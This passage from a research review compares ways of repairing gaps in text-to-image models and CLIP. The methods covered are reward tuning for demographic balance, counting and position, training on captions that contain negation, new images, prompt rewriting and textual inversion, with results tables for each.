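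Balancing one attribute did not balance the others. Tuning for race alone raised the gender score from 0.67 to 0.74. Balancing race and gender together made the generated people younger, and the share aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a target of 25% for older people raised their share to 24.8% and preserved the gains in race and gender.

The repair was much weaker on prompts with a different form. Shen and colleagues tested it on 40 occupation-related captions from a LAION collection, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The race score on these captions fell only from 0.39 to 0.30, and the score for combinations of race and gender from 0.19 to 0.14.

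### Do newer methods reach further?

Chen and colleagues reward each image according to how rare its group is among the images for that prompt, and they tested this method on words not used in training. Their fairness index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the variety of people shown for plain prompts such as "a person" with the variety shown for the most stereotyped of the prompts that add words like "professional" or "poor". On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, variety rose from 0.73 to 0.82 for plain prompts and from 0.37 to 0.56 for stereotyped ones, and the index rose from 0.52 to 0.68.

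The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so some of the gain may come from pictures that merely score well on the classifier. Shen and colleagues saw this happen when they tuned the generator's main network. Some of its new faces looked like one gender to people, but the classifier labelled them as the other. Chen and colleagues' method also balances each attribute separately, so ten white men and ten Black women would count as balanced for both race and gender, despite including no white women or Black men.

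Onoda and colleagues addressed both weaknesses. Their reward credits a set of images for each group that appears in it, and it can treat combinations of race and gender as groups. They also measured the results with two judges that had no part in training. They trained on 1,080 prompts about unspecified people and tested on 200 occupations. The table shows the percentage of people who would have to belong to a different group for all groups to have equal shares, calculated from the published scores of one independent judge.

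| Generator and groups | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, five racial groups | 40 | 18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ten combinations of race and gender | 42 | 23 |
| FLUX.1-dev, five racial groups | 49 | 34 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ten combinations of race and gender | 53 | 43 |

These figures pool images from all 200 jobs, which can hide a lot of stereotyping within each job. If a model drew only white lawyers and only Black nurses, the total would look more balanced than either job. Onoda and colleagues also report that tuning Stable Diffusion raised the share of 16-image sets, each from a single prompt, that contained all five racial groups from 9% to 19%. A generator that drew each group with equal probability for every prompt would reach 86%, so many individual jobs probably still lean towards certain groups.

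The repair also carried over unevenly between kinds of prompt. Training FLUX on prompts about unspecified people did not improve the gender balance in its images of occupations, because the model leans towards one gender for general prompts and the other for occupations. Training on occupation prompts did improve it.

### What balancing costs

Onoda and colleagues' tuning barely changed automatic measures of image quality and did not add people to pictures that shouldn't contain any. Some methods that avoid retraining do more damage. In the same comparison, a method called Weak Guidance balanced race almost as well, but the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.222 to 0.156. *FairImagen* (2025), which changes the numbers that represent the prompt before the model generates an image, lowered that score to 0.152 and improved racial balance only slightly. The method in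 *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reduced a measure of racial imbalance from 0.387 to 0.237, but the pictures became less realistic or less varied: FID, which measures how far generated pictures as a group are from real ones, rose from 72.4 to 87.1.

A model can also overcorrect. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) points out that many debiasing methods leave a model unable to draw the group that used to dominate. Its tests therefore include prompts that name a group as well as neutral ones, since a user who asks for a male engineer should still get one after the default has changed.

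Other methods that change how the model encodes the prompt seem gentler. *LightFair* (2025) adjusts only the text encoders of two older Stable Diffusion models. On 16 prompts from real users, the adjusted models produced almost the same pictures as before. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) requires no training and also shifts the numbers that represent the prompt. It made FLUX's images of firefighters and carpenters more varied, two of the jobs held out to test whether the method generalised. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) had already shown that users could steer the gender balance of the people Stable Diffusion depicts in different occupations while the model was running.

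Adding a request for fairness to the prompt helps much less. Shen and colleagues tested an earlier method that appends phrases such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender". The gender version lowered the gender score from 0.67 to 0.56, and the race version lowered the race score from 0.42 to 0.37.

### Counting and position

Reward tuning has produced its largest measured gains in counting and position, where a program can check the answer. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using GenEval's own scorer as the reward. The scorer finds the objects in a picture and checks their number, colour and position. The training prompts came from the same templates as the test prompts, but in different combinations. Liu and colleagues then tested the tuned model on T2I-CompBench++, which has quite different objects and relationships. Scores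 in the table are out of 100.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, counting | 50 | 95 |
| GenEval, position | 24 | 99 |
| GenEval, giving each object the right colour | 52 | 86 |
| T2I-CompBench++, numbers | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| T2I-CompBench++, position in the plane of the picture | 28.5 | 54.5 |
| T2I-CompBench++, position in depth | 37.4 | 44.7 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 73.4 | 72.4 |

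The two tests use different scorers, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Still, position in the plane carried over best. Position in depth, which GenEval doesn't test, improved less. Texture, which the reward didn't score, got slightly worse. Counting had also carried over only partly when Liu and colleagues asked for more objects than the model had trained on.

GenEval's scorer is unreliable on newer pictures. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. The scorer gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people judged 93.1% of its pictures correct. Part of the scorer was trained on MS-COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above and surrounded by chairs or people, so it can miss a table drawn from another angle. Similarly, in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of 227 pictures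 that the scorer had failed met the prompt.

A model trained against this scorer may partly learn to draw objects in ways that score well. This can't explain most of the improvement, though, because people in Bhatnagar's tests judged 92% of the tuned model's pictures correct on prompts that mentioned a position.

Prompt rewriting achieves something similar on simple prompts, without any training. Kamath and colleagues compared original GenEval prompts with longer versions and had people judge the pictures. With the longer prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 92.8%, and FLUX's from 73.1% to 95.3%. They don't break these totals down by skill, but position is one of GenEval's six categories. Even if all of FLUX's remaining errors had concerned position, it would have got about 70% of those prompts right. Without rewriting, FLUX scored only 22% on position with the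 automatic scorer, and the scorer's errors alone can't explain so large a difference.

Neither remedy does nearly as well on complicated prompts. GenEval 2 includes prompts such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", and people counted a picture as correct only if every element was right. Rewriting raised the share of correct pictures from 14.3% to 19.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, the best result of any model in the study. Kamath and colleagues did not test reward-tuned models, but Wang and Ying did. Using an automatic score, they found that Flow-GRPO brought only a small gain when the model drew one image per prompt.

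Much of the difficulty comes from having to get every element of a prompt right at once. With rewriting, Qwen-Image got 85.3% of individual elements right. If its errors were independent, it would draw a three-element prompt correctly 62% of the time and a ten-element prompt 20% of the time. The average across the test's prompts, which range evenly from three to ten elements, would be 38%, close to the actual 35.8%. Small improvements in each skill would therefore raise the total considerably. But the skills are uneven. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed objects correctly only 60% of the time.

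Developers also want one model to improve at several skills at once. *Flow-OPD* (2026) trains a single model to learn from several others, each tuned separately with Flow-GRPO for GenEval, lettering or human preference. The paper treats the usual alternative, a weighted sum of the rewards, as a poor way to combine many skills.

### Negation in CLIP

CLIP often treats "no dog" much like "dog". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested how often it picked the right description of a picture from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option stated what was in the picture, and 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. Larger and newer encoders did no better.

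The team then tried to supply the missing captions, starting with about ten million captioned web images. For each one, a language model suggested objects that would suit the scene but weren't in the caption, and a detector checked that they were absent from the picture. The language model then wrote three captions that mentioned their absence. In a second collection, each picture had one true caption and three false ones that differed in what they affirmed or denied.

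The next table shows how further training on these captions affected CLIP. The search columns give the percentage of requests that returned the right picture in the top five results. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Further training | Ordinary search | Search with a negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
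| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Both new collections | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on the original captions alone accounts for 6.5 of the 9.8 points gained in negated search, so the negated captions added only about three. Search is also a weak test of understanding because its requests combine an ordinary caption with a remark such as "There is no dog", and a model could do well by learning to ignore the remark. The multiple-choice results are better evidence because ignoring "no" leads to wrong answers. The negated captions clearly helped on that test, but the best version still got nearly half the questions wrong and had become worse at ordinary search.

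An earlier repair, CoN-CLIP, was trained narrowly, on captions built from a fixed template. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it separates negated captions from ordinary ones but gives nearly the same numbers to all negated captions, whatever object they deny. According to *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), CoN-CLIP trains on captions that wrongly deny something in the picture, while another repair, NegationCLIP, trains on captions that correctly say what is absent. *Omni-NegCLIP* aims to handle both kinds and concentrates its retraining on CLIP's front layers.

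*Not Just What's There* (2026) warns that retraining the text encoder can overwrite what CLIP has already learned. Its method adds separate modules for negation and leaves CLIP unchanged.

### Does a frozen text encoder hold the generator back?

CLIP's weakness matters for image generation because several text-to-image models contain CLIP, as *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) notes. Tuning usually changes the generator and leaves the text encoder frozen, so it doesn't restore distinctions that the encoder blurs.

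How much this limits the generator is less clear. Alhamoud and colleagues compared CLIP's summaries of whole captions, but Stable Diffusion's generator receives separate numbers for each piece of the prompt, so "no" may leave some trace. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 also process the prompt with T5, a language model trained only on text. Alhamoud and colleagues found that a different text-only model clearly separated the object and the negation, which suggests that such an encoder can preserve the distinction. Flow-GRPO's gains on position are also encouraging because the tuning left Stable Diffusion 3.5's text encoders frozen, but its reward did not test negation.

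Installing a repaired CLIP in an existing generator may not be enough. The generator learned to draw from the old encoder's outputs, and retraining the encoder also changes its outputs for other prompts, so a developer might have to train the generator on the new outputs. In the meantime, a prompt rewriter could avoid some negations, such as by changing "a plate with no food" to "an empty plate".

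### When only the word is missing

Some things are within a model's ability although no ordinary prompt produces them. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced a way to find a word for them, called textual inversion. The user supplies a few pictures of, say, a particular clay figure. The program adds an invented word to the prompt, represented by a list of numbers v, and searches for the v that minimises the average of

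|noise − noise predicted from the noisy picture and "a photo of v"|²

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, except that the model's weights stay fixed and only v changes. The user can then put the invented word in other prompts to place the figure in new scenes.

When textual inversion works, the frozen model must already have been able to draw the thing, and only a prompt for it was missing. The thing need not have been in the training pictures under another name. That particular clay figure was presumably not in them, but the model could already draw clay, figures and the relevant shapes and colours, and the invented word specifies how to combine them.

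Shen and colleagues applied a related idea to defaults. They left the model unchanged and trained only five invented words to put in front of each prompt. The gender score fell from 0.67 to 0.24, nearly the same as when they tuned the text encoder (0.23) or the generator's main network (0.22). So the model could already draw women in these jobs, and its bias depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

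Textual inversion would also be a good test for euphemisms. If "fat woman" mostly produces pictures that look like diet adverts, a researcher could train an invented word on everyday photographs of fat women. Varied, natural pictures would suggest that the model already had the ability but had learned the wrong associations for "fat". The invented word would not fix the problem for other users, who would still type "fat".

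New captions can restore an ordinary name if someone knows it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, CLIP learned bird species much better from the same photographs when the new captions drew on the alt text as well as the picture.

### When the pictures are missing

Onoda and colleagues state plainly that their method can rebalance what a generator already draws but can't create what it never draws. Lettering gives a rough comparison between tuning and new pictures. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for signs with a given text and rewarded each picture by

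1 − (letters to change, add or remove) / (letters in the requested text)

with a minimum of zero. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The base model already got many letters right, and the reward gave partial credit, so training had plenty to build on. Zeng and colleagues' generators started from less, and only the one trained on text-rich pictures learned to write well. Nobody in either study tried a lettering reward on a generator that could hardly write, so the comparison is indirect.

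Training on new pictures can also change a default, but with some loss of aesthetic quality. Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium further on their collection of about 120,000 faces, most of them real photographs chosen to balance demographic groups. The fairness index rose from 0.52 to 0.62, and an aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.34. Reward tuning raised the index to 0.68 and lowered the aesthetic score only to 5.76. When the model can already draw the people in question, reward tuning appears to work better than training on new photographs.

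### Which remedy has worked for which gap

The table combines these results with those of the earlier experiments on captions and prompts. "Partly shown" means the gain was small or indirect, came with drawbacks, or was limited to CLIP. "Not covered" means none of the studies discussed tested the combination, although others may have. The entry for disability terms refers to the study in which disabled people reworded prompts with little success.

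| Gap | Reward tuning | New captions | New images | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed default for people | Shown on similar prompts, partly shown on others | Not covered | Partly shown, with a loss of quality | Partly shown |
| Counting | Shown on simple prompts, partly shown on others | Partly shown | Not covered | Partly shown |
| Position | Shown on simple prompts, partly shown on others | Partly shown, with a small gain | Not covered | Shown on simple prompts |
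| Negation | Not covered | Partly shown, in CLIP | Not covered | Not covered |
| Pictured, but not under the user's word | Not covered | Partly shown, for bird names in CLIP | Not covered | Mostly failed for disability terms |
| Absent or filtered out | Not covered, and unlikely in theory | Not covered | Partly shown, for lettering | Not covered |
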